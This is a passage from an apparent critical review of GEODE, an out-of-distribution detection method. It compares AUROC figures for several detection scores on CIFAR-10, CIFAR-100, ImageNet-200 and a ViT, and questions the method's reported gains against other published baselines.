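GEODE mainly makes performance more even across scores. With the extra term, the AUROCs on near outliers for CIFAR-10 range from 89.0% to 92.3% over seven scores. The table gives percentages for the six scores with separately reported figures.

| Score | Ordinary training | GEODE without the extra term | GEODE with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 89.42 | 90.30 |
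| Energy | 87.58 | 89.83 | 92.30 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 91.11 | 89.04 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 89.57 | 92.06 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 72.06 | 89.87 |
| SCALE | 82.55 | not reported | 92.19 |

The extra term greatly improves ASH and SCALE but makes KNN worse than with ordinary training. Without the term, KNN does better than with ordinary training and ASH does worse. KNN's 89.04% comes from a single training run, while the other figures in the last column are averages of three runs.

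Abrahao reports that GEODE raised average detection of far outliers for CIFAR-10 from 90.57% to 90.95% with maximum softmax probability, from 90.80% to 91.47% with energy, and from 91.02% to 93.05% with KNN. Energy therefore improved on both kinds of outlier, though only slightly on far ones. The gain with maximum softmax probability came from Textures and Places365, while results on MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers got worse.

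GEODE's gain on far outliers with KNN may not be real. Ding and colleagues report the same near-outlier AUROCs for ordinary training as Abrahao, but a far-outlier AUROC with KNN of 92.96%, compared with Abrahao's 91.02%. GEODE's 93.05% is practically no improvement on 92.96%.

On CIFAR-100, GEODE improved detection of far outliers more than near ones. Compared with ordinary training for 200 epochs, it raised the AUROC on far outliers from 76.49% to 79.70% with maximum softmax probability and from 77.45% to 83.94% with KNN. Again, Ding and colleagues report better results for ordinary training than Abrahao does, 77.76% and 82.40%, after only 100 epochs. On near outliers, GEODE was slightly worse than ordinary training at 200 epochs under all three scores that Abrahao compares, which contradicts the paper's claim that GEODE does better at every matched number of epochs. At 400 epochs it was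 ahead by 0.06 to 0.22 points, which is within the usual variation between runs.

GEODE failed most clearly on ImageNet-200. On near outliers, it did worse than ordinary training with six of the seven scores, losing about one to two points on each. The seventh, KNN, rose by only 0.19 points. On far outliers, all three reported scores fell by about a point, even though GEODE trained for 200 epochs and the ordinary classifier for 90. Abrahao attributes the losses to the weaker collapse on this training set.

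GEODE also did poorly on a transformer. A ViT-B/16 trained with it on enlarged CIFAR-10 images had AUROCs of 67.85% on near outliers and 65.62% on far ones. Abrahao suggests that LayerNorm removed the differences in length that GEODE tries to create. But this was a single run of a network that classified only 74.43% of ID images correctly, and it wasn't compared with a ViT trained without GEODE, which might have detected outliers just as badly.

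### Combining GEODE with real outliers

GEODE performed best when combined with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs on near and far outliers were 95.02% and 96.81% with maximum softmax probability, 95.28% and 97.02% with energy, and 94.79% and 96.86% with KNN. Any one of these scores would detect both kinds well, and KNN's performance no longer drops as it did with outlier exposure alone.

But the size of the KNN improvement is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 91.02% on near outliers for the combination, apparently without the extra term for ID features.

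The overlap between the extra images and Tiny ImageNet also affects the combination of outlier exposure and GEODE. For CIFAR-100 with maximum softmax probability, the combination had the same AUROC as outlier exposure alone on each of the two near sets. Adding GEODE therefore brought no improvement on CIFAR-10 images, where the overlap doesn't help.
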